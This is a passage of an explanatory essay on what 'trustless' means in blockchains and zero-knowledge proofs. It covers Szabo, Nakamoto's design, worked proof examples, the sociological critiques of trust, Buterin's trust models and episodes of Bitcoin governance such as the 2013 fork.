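# The "trustless" claim and where trust goes in cryptographic systems

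## Trust, third parties and zero-knowledge proofs

Engineers and promoters call a cryptographic system "trustless" when its users do not have to rely on any particular person or institution. They mostly use the word for blockchains, which are records of transactions that many computers keep in common. A bank's customers depend on the bank to record balances honestly and pass payments on, but users of Bitcoin, the first blockchain currency, depend on no such company because anyone with a computer can check the whole record. Zero-knowledge proofs extend the idea to inspection. They let the owner of secret data show that a claim about it is true without revealing the data, so the owner does not have to let an inspector in and others do not have to take the inspector's word. Some researchers now propose that AI developers use these proofs to show that a model complies with a rule without handing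 the model over.

Security engineers describe what cryptographic systems depend on by listing trust assumptions, which are conditions on how a person or organisation must behave for a system's guarantee to hold. A trusted third party is an intermediary that can break the guarantee by itself. Strictly, "trustless" means that a guarantee needs no trust assumptions. People also use the word more loosely to mean that the guarantee needs none about a particular party, usually a bank, which is a much easier claim to defend.

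### The complaint against third parties

The complaint behind the word "trustless" is older than Bitcoin. In *The God Protocols*, Nick Szabo (1997) imagined the ideal intermediary as a God who is on everybody's side. All the parties send God their inputs, and God works out the result, returns it to them and reveals nothing else. Szabo objected that people often have to treat human intermediaries as if they met this ideal, when they fall well short of it.

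Nick Szabo's *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001) argues that a designer who writes "trusted third party" into a protocol passes the security problem to an organisation that somebody must now build, staff and audit. Szabo's main example came from his own work on certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. A browser opening an encrypted connection needs evidence that the key at the other end belongs to the intended site and not to an impostor, and the designers of web encryption assumed that a third party would supply it. Verisign, the earliest and most popular of these companies, could charge several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption code itself cost a few dollars. Its procedure for identifying customers was also far more exposed to attack than the cryptography. Most websites can now get certificates free, but even strong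 encryption still doesn't protect users if an authority vouches for an impostor.

Szabo proposed that designers list every third party, write down what each one is and is not expected to do, estimate the cost and the risk, and only then fit the protocol around the cheapest and simplest of them. Because no protocol is fully free of assumptions about third parties, he concluded that "all security protocols have security holes". He expected designers to replace a complicated third party with simpler ones plus mathematics more often than with mathematics alone.

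One of his examples shows why trust assumptions have to be stated separately for each guarantee. In a mix, a system devised by the cryptographer David Chaum, a message passes through a chain of N relays so that outsiders cannot trace it. The sender's privacy survives if any one of the relays is honest, which is a 1-of-N assumption, but the message is delivered only if all N relays work. Privacy therefore rests on a much weaker assumption than delivery, and calling the whole system "trusted" or "trustless" would hide this difference.

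### How a blockchain replaces the bank

In *Bitcoin* (2008), Satoshi Nakamoto, a pseudonym whose owner is still unknown, applied the complaint to banks. Nakamoto argued that banks cannot avoid mediating disputes, so payments through them are never completely final. Mediation costs money, which rules out very small payments, and merchants who fear a reversal ask customers for more information than the sale requires. Nakamoto proposed payments "based on cryptographic proof instead of trust", and listed "No mint or other trusted parties" among the system's properties in the message that announced the paper, *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008). Neither Szabo's essay nor Nakamoto's paper contains the word "trustless".

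Digital signatures already solved part of the problem. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. An owner passes on an electronic coin by signing it over to the next owner's public key, and the payee can check the whole chain of signatures. But the payee cannot see whether the owner has also signed the same coin over to somebody else, which is called double-spending. The usual solution was a mint, a central office that saw every transaction and knew which came first, but the whole currency then depended on the company that ran the mint.

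Nakamoto's alternative lets everybody see every transaction and gives strangers a way to agree on the order. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same string.

1. Users broadcast their transactions to the network, and each participating computer, or node, gathers new ones into a block. The block includes the hash of the block before it, which makes the blocks a chain.
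2. The node varies a number inside the block until the block's own hash begins with a required quantity of zeros. There is no known shortcut, so this takes many attempts. Each further zero bit doubles the average work, yet anyone can check the result by computing a single hash. The result is called a proof of work.
3. The successful node broadcasts its block. Other nodes accept it only if every transaction in it is valid and spends coins that nobody has spent before, and they show acceptance by building the next block on top.
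4. If two versions of the chain compete, nodes follow the longer one, the one with the most work behind it.

The creator of a block receives new coins and transaction fees, which pay for the electricity. Voting by computing power also prevents anyone from winning simply by obtaining many internet addresses, as they could if each address had one vote.

To undo a payment, an attacker must redo the work of its block and all later blocks, then overtake the honest nodes, which keep adding blocks. Let *p* be the probability that honest nodes find the next block and *q* the probability that the attacker does. An attacker who is *z* blocks behind has a (*q*/*p*)^*z* chance of ever catching up if *q* is smaller than *p*, and is certain to catch up otherwise. Nakamoto also allows for blocks the attacker may have prepared in secret while the payee waits. The payee must wait for 5 blocks, or about fifty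 minutes at one block every ten minutes, to bring the risk below one in a thousand if the attacker has 10 per cent of the computing power. The wait rises to 24 blocks if the attacker has 30 per cent and to 340 blocks, or more than two days, at 45 per cent, and no wait is long enough if the attacker has half.

A payee can use the formula to calculate the risk for any value of *q*, but has to choose that value based on a belief about other people. Nakamoto states this trust assumption openly, saying that the system is secure as long as honest nodes control more computing power than any group of attackers acting together. The paper supports the assumption by arguing that someone with a majority of the power ought to earn more by collecting new coins under the rules than by wrecking the currency in which those coins have value. This is plausible for an attacker who wants money, but less convincing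 for one who wants the currency to fail.

An attacker who overpowers the network still cannot create coins from nothing or take other people's coins, because nodes reject invalid transactions however long the chain is. The attacker can only take back their own payments. Users who run a full node have this protection. Nakamoto also describes a lighter method for users who store only a summary of each block, but concedes that fabricated transactions can fool them for as long as an attacker overpowers the network.

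Bitcoin's design removes dependence on one identifiable company that can reverse or refuse a payment. If one node ignores a valid transaction, another can include it. Users also lose the benefits of a bank having those powers, such as the return of money to fraud victims. Nakamoto suggests escrow to protect buyers but does not specify who would settle a dispute.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

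A blockchain removes the record-keeper by making the records public, which doesn't help someone whose records must stay secret. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff addressed this problem in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989, with a shorter version in 1985). They imagined a protocol that would be secure if, at a certain point, an angel, much like Szabo's deity, told one party whether the other was telling the truth. They wanted a kind of proof that could replace the angel.

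A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, who makes the proof, and a verifier, who checks it. Both can see the statement being proved, but the prover also holds a witness, the secret data that makes the statement true. The proof must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that no prover, however they cheat, can get a false statement accepted except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement, even if they break the rules.

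One protocol in the paper uses numbers small enough to follow by hand. All the arithmetic is modulo 77, so each multiplication keeps only the remainder after dividing by 77. The statement is that 23 has a square root modulo 77. The witness is 10, because 10 × 10 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. The prover wants to convince the verifier that the statement is true without revealing the 10.

1. The prover picks a fresh random number, say 6, and sends its square, 36.
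2. The verifier tosses a coin and announces the result.
3. On heads, the prover reveals the 6, and the verifier checks that its square is 36. On tails, the prover sends the random number times the witness, 6 × 10 = 60. The verifier checks that 60 × 60 gives the same remainder as 36 × 23. Both leave 58.

The protocol is complete because a prover who knows the witness can always answer. To see why it is sound, suppose a cheat falsely claims that 2 has a square root modulo 77. Expecting tails, the cheat picks 9, whose square leaves 4 modulo 77, and sends 2 as the opening number, because 2 × 2 is also 4. The 9 passes the check on tails, but heads requires a square root of 2, which doesn't exist. No opening number works for both results, since dividing the tails answer by the heads answer would give a square root of 2. The cheat therefore passes each round with probability at most 1/2. The probability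 of passing every round is at most 1 in 1,048,576 after 20 rounds and about one in a billion after 30.

Zero knowledge follows from the same trick. Anyone who decides in advance how the coin will fall can choose the answer first and work backwards to an opening number that fits, without knowing the witness. The verifier could produce such rounds alone, and they would look exactly like the real ones, so the verifier learns nothing further from the real ones. The prover must not answer both heads and tails for the same opening number, however, because the verifier could then divide 60 by 6 to find the secret.

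With a number as small as 77, anyone can find the secret 10 by trial. Real protocols use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which nobody has published a fast way to find the secret on ordinary computers. Because anyone can forge a record of the conversation, the record convinces only the person who tossed the coin. To make a proof that anyone can check, designers usually replace the coin with a hash of the prover's earlier messages, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The prover then cannot choose the challenges freely, and nobody has to be present to issue them.

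### Commitments, and proofs of almost anything

Commitments extend zero-knowledge proofs beyond statements about square roots. A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data so that the data cannot later change unnoticed. Blum (1987), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, pictured commitments as locked boxes that the verifier holds and only the prover can unlock. The prover cannot change what is in the boxes, and the verifier cannot look inside one until the prover opens it.

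In Blum's protocol, the prover knows a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. For a map of five towns, the prover shuffles the towns in each round and locks their names in five boxes. Ten more locked boxes, one for each pair of towns, hold a 1 if a road joins the pair and a 0 if not. The verifier then asks the prover either to open all fifteen boxes, which shows that they contain the right map, or to open only the five pair boxes on the route, which shows that five roads form a closed loop but not which towns they join. A prover who knows no route can lock up either the true map or a false one that contains such a loop, but one of the verifier's two requests will expose the cheat in either case. The probability that a cheat survives *k* rounds is at most 1/2^*k*.

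In software, a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse replaces the boxes. The contents stay hidden only as long as nobody finds a way to reverse the function, so this part of the guarantee depends on a belief about mathematics, not about anyone's conduct.

The route puzzle matters because many other questions can be translated into puzzles like it. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that if secure encryption exists, every statement whose witness a computer can check quickly has a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof can show that hidden payments add up, or that a program run on the data behind a commitment gives a particular output. It can't establish that the committed data are the right data or that the statement is worth proving.

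### Two senses of trust

People who argue over whether such systems are trustless often mean different things by trust. In *Trust in blockchain-based systems*, Becker and Bodó (2021) found that some authors, following computer science, treat trust as an attribute of the technical system, while others, more often social scientists, treat it as a set of expectations between people. Many of the works they surveyed do not define the word precisely.

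Engineers use "trust" to mean a trust assumption. Szabo recommended a test for it, which he credited to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others: replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". A protocol with a trusted third party then becomes a protocol that is vulnerable to a third party, which sounds much less reassuring. Trust in this sense is a drawback that designers should try to reduce. But Szabo saw that the substitution doesn't work outside protocol design, where a man who says he trusts his wife with the children doesn't mean that the arrangement has a weakness.

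His example belongs to the other sense of trust, a social relation in which one person accepts being vulnerable to another's discretion. Teng (2022), in *What does it mean to trust blockchain technology?*, distinguishes this from reliance, the prediction that someone or something will perform, as when one relies on a bridge. On the more demanding accounts that Teng reviews, trust also involves a belief that the other party is committed to those who depend on them, which is why a failure can feel like betrayal and not just bad luck. Philosophers who hold such a view may call a blockchain trustless simply because software has no will and so is not the kind of thing one can trust. This claim about the concept of trust leaves open whether the software is safe. Teng thinks the label is misleading, mainly because most users know too little to check the system themselves.

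Trust in either sense can exist without the other. Someone who checks a proof on a laptop is exposed to the maker of its processor, even if they have never thought about that company. Someone who receives a signed letter may have complete faith in the courier, but they don't rely on the courier to leave the letter unaltered, because the signature would reveal tampering by anyone who carried it. A system can therefore remove the social relation and leave the exposure in place, so the engineer's sense is the one to use when asking whether a guarantee will hold.

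With this sense of trust, one can also find the remaining trusted parties one at a time, by asking who can still make the guarantee false once the bank or the inspector is gone. Goldwasser and her colleagues observed that their verifier need not trust the prover, only the randomness of its own coin. But somebody supplied the coin, and a prover who can predict its tosses can pass every round while falsely claiming that a number has a square root. Somebody also programmed the verifier. In the protocol modulo 77, the verifier must reject any opening number or answer that shares a factor with 77. If the programmer leaves out these checks, a cheat can send 0, answer 0 to both heads and tails, and convince the verifier that any number has a square root. Neither the supplier of the coin nor the programmer appears in the definition of the proof, and neither is a third party in the sense that a bank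 is.

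## The argument that trust moves instead of disappearing

People who accept a zero-knowledge proof rely on whoever programmed the verifier, but they seldom think about that person because they never decided to rely on them. Critics of the word "trustless" argue that blockchains hide this kind of dependence at a much larger scale. In their view, users stop relying on a bank but start relying on programmers, the exchanges where people buy and sell coins, and miners, who run the nodes that compete to add blocks.

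Becker and Bodó found two camps in the academic literature. Some writers call blockchains trustless or trust-free because strangers can use them to transact without trusting each other. Others reply that the network depends on trust at many points. They include Vidan and Lehdonvirta, who have studied Bitcoin, and Angela Walch, who has written about software developers. Both camps can be right, because a buyer may not need to trust the seller even though both depend on the same programmers.

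The same dispute arises over smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out agreements automatically. Suppose one pays farmers after a drought. Nobody can stop it from running as written, but it depends on someone to supply the rainfall data. That supplier, which engineers call an oracle, can make the contract pay out wrongly by reporting false data, without breaking any cryptography.

### Confidence that rests on other people

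*Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) bases its version of the critique on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. A used-car buyer shows trust by relying on the dealer despite knowing that the car may be a dud, and takes part of the blame if the choice turns out badly. Someone with confidence expects a thing to work without weighing the alternatives, like a passenger who boards a plane without understanding how it flies, and blames somebody else if it fails.

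De Filippi and her colleagues argue that a blockchain produces confidence. When they wrote, anyone who understood Bitcoin's rules could predict that each new block would create 12.5 bitcoins and that a block would appear about every ten minutes, whereas a central bank can decide to issue more money. Bitcoin's issuance has remained predictable, with the reward falling to 3.125 bitcoins on the schedule that the rules prescribe. They trace this confidence to the cryptography, to code that anyone can inspect, and to rewards that make it profitable for miners to obey the rules. They add that mathematics needs no trust to the extent that people can prove how it works. This qualification is significant because nobody has proved that the hash functions in a blockchain are hard to reverse.

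They then argue that the confidence is only justified if certain people behave well, and they name four groups:

- Large businesses, such as the leading exchanges and mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. In September 2019 the three largest pools on Bitcoin controlled nearly half of its computing power, and so did the two largest on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts.
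- Core developers, a handful of whom decide which changes enter the main version of the software.
- Holders of coins and other users, whose interests conflict when the network has to decide on a change.
- Regulators, who can make it easier or harder for established institutions to use a blockchain.

In an example from the sociologist Adam Seligman, a client may be confident that a plumber can mend a pipe, but would need a good deal of trust to leave a child in the plumber's care. Coin holders similarly expect developers to write sound code, then find that the developers also make political decisions that affect what the coins are worth.

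Users must trust all four of these groups, but the groups have very different powers. A regulator can depress the price of a coin but can't reverse a payment. Pools with a majority of the computing power can reverse their own payments but can't spend anyone else's coins. A list of trusted groups is therefore not very informative unless it includes what each could do to users.

The argument also shifts between two senses of "trust". For Luhmann, trust involves a conscious choice, and most people who pay with bitcoin have never thought about the mining pools, so they can't be trusting the pools in his sense. De Filippi and colleagues themselves say that the average user may be in a state of confidence. So when they write that having confidence in the system means trusting everyone who runs it, "trusting" has to mean being exposed to those people, which is the engineer's sense. Their conclusion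 holds on that reading, but then confidence has not replaced trust. Users are as exposed as before, and feeling assured gives them less reason to find out who they are exposed to.

In the sequel, *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?*, de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025) extended the argument to the history of the web. Large online platforms dealt with mistrust between strangers by making a company the authority, and blockchains deal with it through technical guarantees. They argue that each solution brings new risks and burdens of governance and so shifts the problem "in a new direction". But they grant that no participant can change a public blockchain's rules alone. Founders, developers, pools and exchanges have what they call soft power, meaning that they have to persuade others to go along, whereas a bank can freeze an account without persuading anybody.

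### What a bank's customer gives up

In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology* (2019), the security engineer Bruce Schneier accepted that Bitcoin removes certain intermediaries. He argued that it shifts some of the trust in people and institutions to the cryptography, protocols, software, computers and network. His main objection was that any of these may be a single point of failure.

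Schneier lists four things that induce people to behave well: morals, reputation, institutions with laws behind them, and security systems such as locks and audits. Banking uses all four. A bank that loses a customer's money risks its reputation and must answer to a regulator, and rules limit the customer's loss. A blockchain relies much more on the security system, and if that fails, users may have no other protection. Schneier gives the example of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who lost $70,000 worth of bitcoin in a scam. Banks can reverse a payment, but nobody could reverse the bitcoin transfer, and a swindler can profit from that difference.

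Kevin Werbach's *Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust* (2018), which Schneier summarises, distinguishes four architectures of trust. In peer-to-peer trust, people rely on each other directly. In leviathan trust, they can make contracts with strangers because a government will help to settle disputes. In intermediary trust, a company such as a credit card network stands between buyer and seller. Distributed trust is the kind that blockchains provide. Real arrangements often combine these. A credit card customer, for example, relies on the card company and on the courts and regulators that can discipline it. Someone who moves from a card to bitcoin therefore gives up the card company and also the state's protection, which was largely attached to it.

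Schneier's list of ways to "lose all of your money" is less careful. It includes a hacked exchange, a hacked wallet, a bug in a smart contract and a forgotten password. Forgetting a password involves no misconduct by anyone else, and users can avoid exchanges if they look after their own keys. Schneier answers the second point well by noting that in practice almost everyone uses one of a few wallets and one of a few exchanges, whatever the design permits. He also noted that a single company made most of the mining hardware. Critics who look at actual use will therefore find far more trusted parties than defenders who count only those that users cannot avoid.

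Schneier ended by asking anyone considering a blockchain whether it would change the system of trust in any meaningful way or only shift trust around. He also asked how people could abuse trust in the new system, and whether that would be better or worse than the abuses possible in the old one. He expected the answers to favour ordinary systems. They probably do for a customer in a country with honest courts, but someone whose government freezes its opponents' accounts might answer differently. Schneier does not compare how often each kind of system fails.

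### Why people still believe in Bitcoin

*In blockchain we trust* (Pecis, Cervi and Introna, 2025) sets out to explain why users' faith has survived the scandals of the past decade, which is surprising if they depend on so many people. The price of a bitcoin fell from $64,000 in 2021 to below $16,000 in 2022, and FTX, a large exchange, collapsed. Yet by February 2025 all bitcoins together were worth about $1.96 trillion.

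The researchers studied how 81 public texts discussed trust, focusing on three disputed moments: the launch of bitcoin futures trading in Chicago in December 2017, that year's dispute over block size, and the 2022 crash. They found two ideologies, which they call technical sovereignty and peer-to-peer neoliberalism. The first holds that Bitcoin deserves trust because its code is neutral and open to everyone. The second treats Bitcoin as a political project that frees people from authorities and leaves them to bear their own risk. The exchange Coinbase assures readers that the network has never been hacked. Binance, another exchange, explains the slogan "Do Your Own Research" and warns against relying on any single source.

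The slogan suggests that trust also moves to the user, whom most lists leave out. A person who is told to do their own research and then loses money apparently has only themselves to blame. This fits badly with the idea of a confidence machine because, by Luhmann's definitions, people blame themselves when trust fails and others when confidence fails. Bitcoin's promoters seem to offer confidence in advance but treat losses afterwards as a matter of personal choice.

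Pecis and colleagues conclude that trust in Bitcoin is never settled and that its supporters have to keep renewing it. Their evidence supports a narrower claim about how people who promote Bitcoin talk about trust. Of the 81 texts, 51 came from trading platforms and information outlets, and platforms have an interest in reassuring their customers. The study doesn't establish why anyone holds the currency, and a speculator who expects the price to rise may trust nobody. Trust in Bitcoin may also have survived the collapse of FTX partly because FTX was a company that held coins for its customers, and its failure was not evidence of a fault in Bitcoin's rules. De Filippi and her colleagues mention a similar pattern in American politics, where Watergate ruined trust in President Nixon without ending confidence in democracy.

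### Counting who has to behave well

Defenders of blockchains can accept nearly all of these dependencies and still object that the critics treat them as equal. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made this case in his August 2020 essay "Trust Models", which also appears in his book *Proof of Stake*. He defines trust as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people", which covers walking past strangers who might have knives as well as running somebody else's code. By that definition, he says, no blockchain application is fully trustless, but some come much closer than others. He proposes comparing them by how many people must behave as expected, out of how many, what motives those people need, and how badly the system fails if they behave otherwise.

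The first two can be quantified. Suppose each party has a probability *q* of being dishonest, independently of the rest. A 1-of-*N* assumption fails only if all *N* are dishonest, which has probability *q*^*N*. If *q* is 0.2 and there are ten parties, that is about one in ten million. If there is also a probability *c* that one shared cause corrupts all of them at once, the probability of failure becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*N*. With *c* at 1 per cent, it rises to about 1 per cent, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. The table applies the same figures to the other arrangements Buterin describes.

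| Who must behave well | Buterin's example | Failure rate, independent parties | Failure rate with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only party | A centralised service | 20% | 21% |
| All 10 | None; he calls this "dystopian" | 89% | 89% |
| More than half of 10 | Miners | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 3 of 10 | People who might catch a software bug | 1 in 13,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 of 10 | A trusted setup | 1 in 10 million | 1.0% |

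A trusted setup is a one-time procedure that generates the public parameters for a proof system. Participants are supposed to destroy their secret inputs, and in the usual design the setup is secure if at least one of them does.

The spread in the third column is the defenders' best argument. The ten parties are equally honest in every row, yet the failure rate ranges from 89 per cent down to one in ten million. Under an honest-majority rule, increasing the number of parties from ten to 100 also lowers the independent failure rate from 3.3 per cent to about one in fifty billion, which agrees with Buterin's remark that a blockchain with a few dominant miners is much less interesting than one with many.

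The last column shows how much of this depends on the parties failing independently. If a shared cause makes all of them fail together 1 per cent of the time, three parties under a 1-of-*N* rule fail 1.8 per cent of the time and ten fail 1.0 per cent. Adding more parties cannot bring the rate below 1 per cent. Shared causes are plausible, since ten organisations may run the same faulty program, answer to the same government or take money from the same investor. Buterin asks whether the parties need to be uncoordinated, but the labels "1 of N" and "N/2 of N" don't include the answer, which can matter more than *N*.

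Buterin's fourth comparison, how badly things go wrong, separates two kinds of failure. In a liveness failure, users temporarily can't do something, such as withdraw their coins. In a safety failure, something happens that the system should have prevented, such as a theft. He applies this to rollups, services that process many transactions away from the main blockchain and post the results to it. In a ZK rollup, the operator must also post a cryptographic proof that the results follow the rules. He concludes that an operator may delay a withdrawal but that there is no risk of a safety failure.

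That verdict holds for the operators and miners Buterin counted, but not for whoever programmed the verifier. A few paragraphs earlier, he himself observes that even the correctness of software usually depends on a few people out of many catching the bugs. He says that removing the last bit of trust from another part of the system is then like fitting a steel door to a house with open windows. His method of counting is sound, but the result depends on which parties he includes.

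### Requirements for a trustless system

In November 2025 Buterin and two colleagues at the Ethereum Foundation, Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner, published *The Trustless Manifesto*. Much of it consists of tests that a developer could apply. Under these tests, users must authorise their own actions, anyone must be able to verify the results from public data, and every valid transaction must get through within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. If an operator disappears, another must be able to take over without asking permission, which they call the walkaway test. Ordinary people must be able to take part, and the protocol's public rules, not private deals, must govern participants' incentives.

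"The Trustless Manifesto" sets out three laws. No step should depend on private information held by one party, apart from the user's own keys. Anyone who follows the public rules should be able to replace a party that forwards or executes transactions. Every outcome should be verifiable.

This is a more modest ideal than the word "trustless" suggests. The second law permits intermediaries as long as users can replace them, and allowing them concedes much of the critics' argument. The ideal is still more demanding than much existing practice, in which a few wallets and exchanges serve most users. The laws offer less protection against a mistake that every operator shares, because a replacement who follows the same public rules will usually run the same code, including its bugs. The third law makes checking possible, but someone still has to do it.

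A week after the manifesto appeared, Buterin (2025) spoke in *Why Trustlessness Now?* about how easily trustlessness erodes. This could happen without any bad intent. For example, a developer might send all users through one company's node because setup is quicker. Most users never change the setting, and after a few years the company can decide whose transactions go through. Developers who resist such conveniences spend more and lose customers. When the Ethereum Foundation recommitted to similar principles in another manifesto in March 2026, some of the currency's supporters complained that these principles were at odds with its commercial success, according to DL News' *Ethereum bulls clash over manifesto ‘180’ that reaffirms cypherpunk ideals*.

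### Conserved, transferred or reduced

People who say that trust moves may mean that the total amount of trust never changes, that some people have lost the power to break a guarantee and others have gained it, or that dependence on others shrinks but never reaches zero. Critics move between these claims, though evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The idea that trust is conserved comes closest to being stated outright in EJ Spode's reply to Buterin, which Blockcast reposted as *Explore the Vitalki Buterin trust model*. Spode argued that decentralised finance only redistributes trust and makes it more dangerous by making it harder to see. Spode is right to warn about visibility, but trust is not conserved on any measure that tracks risk. If one party with a 20 per cent chance of dishonesty is replaced by ten such parties, of whom only one needs to be honest, the failure rate falls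 to 1 per cent even with the shared cause included, and the other 19 points of risk have not moved to anyone else.

Chaum's mix illustrates the same point without probabilities. Adding an eleventh relay to a chain of ten gives nobody a new way to expose the sender, but it adds one more relay that can lose the message. A sender who can try another route may gladly accept slightly less reliability for more privacy, though someone who believes trust is conserved could cite the added risk of loss as support. Defining trust as the number of people involved could also save the conservation thesis, but that number can rise while the risk falls, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone should worry.

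Trust often does move from one party to another, but this has to be shown for each user. A person who closes a bank account and leaves bitcoins on an exchange has replaced one company with another, and may have lost a regulator's protection. The critics are right about that person. Someone who holds their own keys and runs a full node doesn't rely on a company to hold their money, though they still depend on developers and on an honest majority of miners. Even when trust does move, that is a problem only if the new party fails more often than the old one or its failures do more harm. Replacing a dishonest bank with an honest exchange, for example, would be an improvement.

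The remaining claim, that trust shrinks but never to zero, has support on both sides of the dispute. Buterin says applications are never fully trustless, and De Filippi and colleagues say blockchains reduce the need to trust any one participant without eliminating trust. The claim that trust never reaches zero holds in practice, since hardly anyone will write their own software and build their own processor.

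Cryptography doesn't always reduce trust. If each party independently has a 20 per cent chance of failing, a design that needs all ten parties to behave well has an 89 per cent chance of failing, compared with 20 per cent for relying on one of them. Trust is reduced when the new parties are unlikely to fail together and only some of them are needed, and cryptography doesn't ensure either condition. The version of the relocation argument worth keeping is that a proof or a blockchain may greatly reduce the trust required, but whether it does depends on who must still be trusted.

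### Questions to ask about each remaining party

Four questions, drawn from both the critics and the defenders, are enough to find out.

1. **What must this party do right?** The answer should name a guarantee and an action. "Users trust the miners" is too vague to test, whereas "no group with most of the computing power rewrites recent blocks" says what would count as a breach.

2. **How many must fail together?** This takes in Buterin's count and the shared causes that it leaves out. Ten participants in a trusted setup who all use the same flawed software may amount to one party.

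3. **Would anyone notice a failure?** An exchange that stops paying withdrawals will hear from its customers within hours. If participants in a trusted setup secretly keep and combine their inputs, they can make false proofs that look exactly like true ones, and the fraud may go on for years. Detection also depends on people with the skill and the time to look, which open code makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

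4. **Can users leave the party or replace it?** Miners can move to another pool, and users can choose another wallet. They can't so easily choose another main version of the software when everyone they trade with uses the current one. Leaving also comes too late for coins that are already gone, so a right to leave is worth most where the party can cause delay and least where it can cause a loss that nobody can reverse.

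## Developers, miners and holders of upgrade keys

A blockchain usually runs without anyone having to decide anything. Nodes check transactions, miners add blocks, and the software's rules stay the same. People have to step in when the software fails or users disagree about changing it, and those occasions show who has power over the rules.

De Filippi and Loveluck (2016), in *The invisible politics of Bitcoin*, distinguish governance by the infrastructure, in which the protocol resolves conflicts automatically (for example, by having nodes follow the longest chain), from governance of the infrastructure, in which people choose and change the protocol. Nakamoto designed no procedure for choosing or changing the protocol. Nakamoto left the project in 2011 and passed control of the main code to the programmer Gavin Andresen, who shared it with four others. Anybody could propose a change, but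 only these core developers could accept it into the main version. De Filippi and Loveluck call this arrangement technocratic, though they grant that users and miners can veto changes by refusing to run new code.

In *Understanding Crypto 15*, a Rational Reminder podcast interview, the sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta compared Bitcoin with ancient Athens. The Athenians used a stone machine to pick officials by lot, and made laws in public assemblies. Mining resembles the lottery because it gives the job of recording transactions to a different, randomly chosen miner about every ten minutes, but Bitcoin has no equivalent of the assembly.

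### How people repaired Bitcoin

Vidan and Lehdonvirta (2018) studied three cases between 2013 and 2015 in which Bitcoin broke down. They found that a few individuals at critical points managed the system through improvised negotiations, so users implicitly had to trust them. Bitcoin's promoters had promised money governed by incorruptible code, and *Mine the Gap* calls the distance between that promise and this reliance on a few individuals the "promissory gap".

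One emergency from those years shows how such negotiations work. On 11 March 2013, a miner using version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software produced a block that version 0.7 rejected as too large. Nodes on the two versions began to follow different chains, so a merchant on one chain might accept a payment that did not exist on the other. Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* reconstructs the response from the developers' public chat log.

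About two-thirds of the computing power was on the 0.8 chain. Andresen at first favoured that side, citing the "first rule of bitcoin: majority hashpower wins". Two other developers, Luke Dashjr and Pieter Wuille, noticed that version 0.8 accepted every block that 0.7 produced, but 0.7 would never accept the large block. If most miners went back to 0.7, its chain would become the longer one and every node would follow it. If they stayed on 0.8, the split would last until everybody with older software had upgraded.

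The operator of BTC Guild, a pool with 20 to 30 per cent of all computing power, offered to decide alone which chain would win, and asked the developers to confirm that this was right. The developers agreed about forty minutes after discovering the split. Some of them also held a key for sending alerts to every node, which they used to tell miners to stop running version 0.8. Within hours the 0.7 chain had caught up, and the network discarded 24 blocks from the 0.8 chain. By Nakamoto's formula, a payee who waits for 24 blocks is safe even against an attacker with 30 per cent of the power. Most payments survived because they appeared on both chains, but one user spent $10,000 twice at the payment company OKPay and then publicly explained how.

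Princeton CITP concludes that centralised decision-making saved Bitcoin from a long and perhaps permanent split. Buterin thought Bitcoin would have carried on if the developers had done nothing, with some inconvenience for users of version 0.7. Even if he is right, the developers and one pool operator chose between the chains, and they chose the one with less work behind it. They couldn't order anyone to follow them. BTC Guild gave up its recent earnings to switch, and this persuaded other miners because it made clear which chain would win.

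In June 2014, one mining pool, GHash, seemed to control more than half of Bitcoin's computing power, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014). The software was working correctly, but none of its rules can stop a pool from growing too large. Nakamoto had assumed that honest miners would hold most of the computing power, and that assumption had come to depend on a single organisation.

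The dispute over block size concerned Nakamoto's limit of one megabyte per block, which allowed only three or four transactions a second. In August 2015 Andresen and another developer, Mike Hearn, released a rival version, Bitcoin XT. It would raise the limit to eight megabytes if, at any time from January 2016, 75 per cent of the latest 1,000 blocks carried a signal of support. Opponents argued that larger blocks would drive out people who ran nodes on home computers. Some popular Bitcoin websites banned XT's supporters, and attackers flooded the servers of businesses that backed it. XT won too few users, Hearn resigned, and its supporters abandoned the project in January 2016. Technical skill had been enough to find a solution in 2013, when everybody wanted one working chain, but the parties to this dispute wanted different things and had no procedure for deciding between them.

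### How belief in trustlessness survived

Vidan and Lehdonvirta identify four strategies that people used to uphold the trustless account of Bitcoin in spite of such episodes.

One way to defend the "trustless" claim is to conflate people with devices. Andresen's remark about majority hashpower could be an example, since it makes the outcome sound like a property of machines when the operator of BTC Guild was about to decide it. Another is to assume that everyone is economically rational, so miners would never damage a currency that pays them. Lehdonvirta told Rational Reminder that real people don't always behave this way, and that an attacker may profit outside the network. A third is to appeal to technical expertise by telling critics that they don't understand the technology. Lehdonvirta complained that this argument is circular when believers accept only other believers as experts.

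Lehdonvirta considers the remaining strategy, explaining contradictions as temporary bugs, the most important. Whenever someone points to a person whom users have to trust, supporters reply that the next version will remove the need. He compares this to faith, but it is also a prediction that sometimes comes true. Although Bitcoin still depends on developers, they later retired its alert system, so nobody can now use the system's key to send messages to every node.

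The four strategies explain how people can keep calling Bitcoin trustless, but they don't show that its safeguards are worthless. An economic incentive may restrain most miners most of the time even if it guarantees nothing.

### How concentrated the power is

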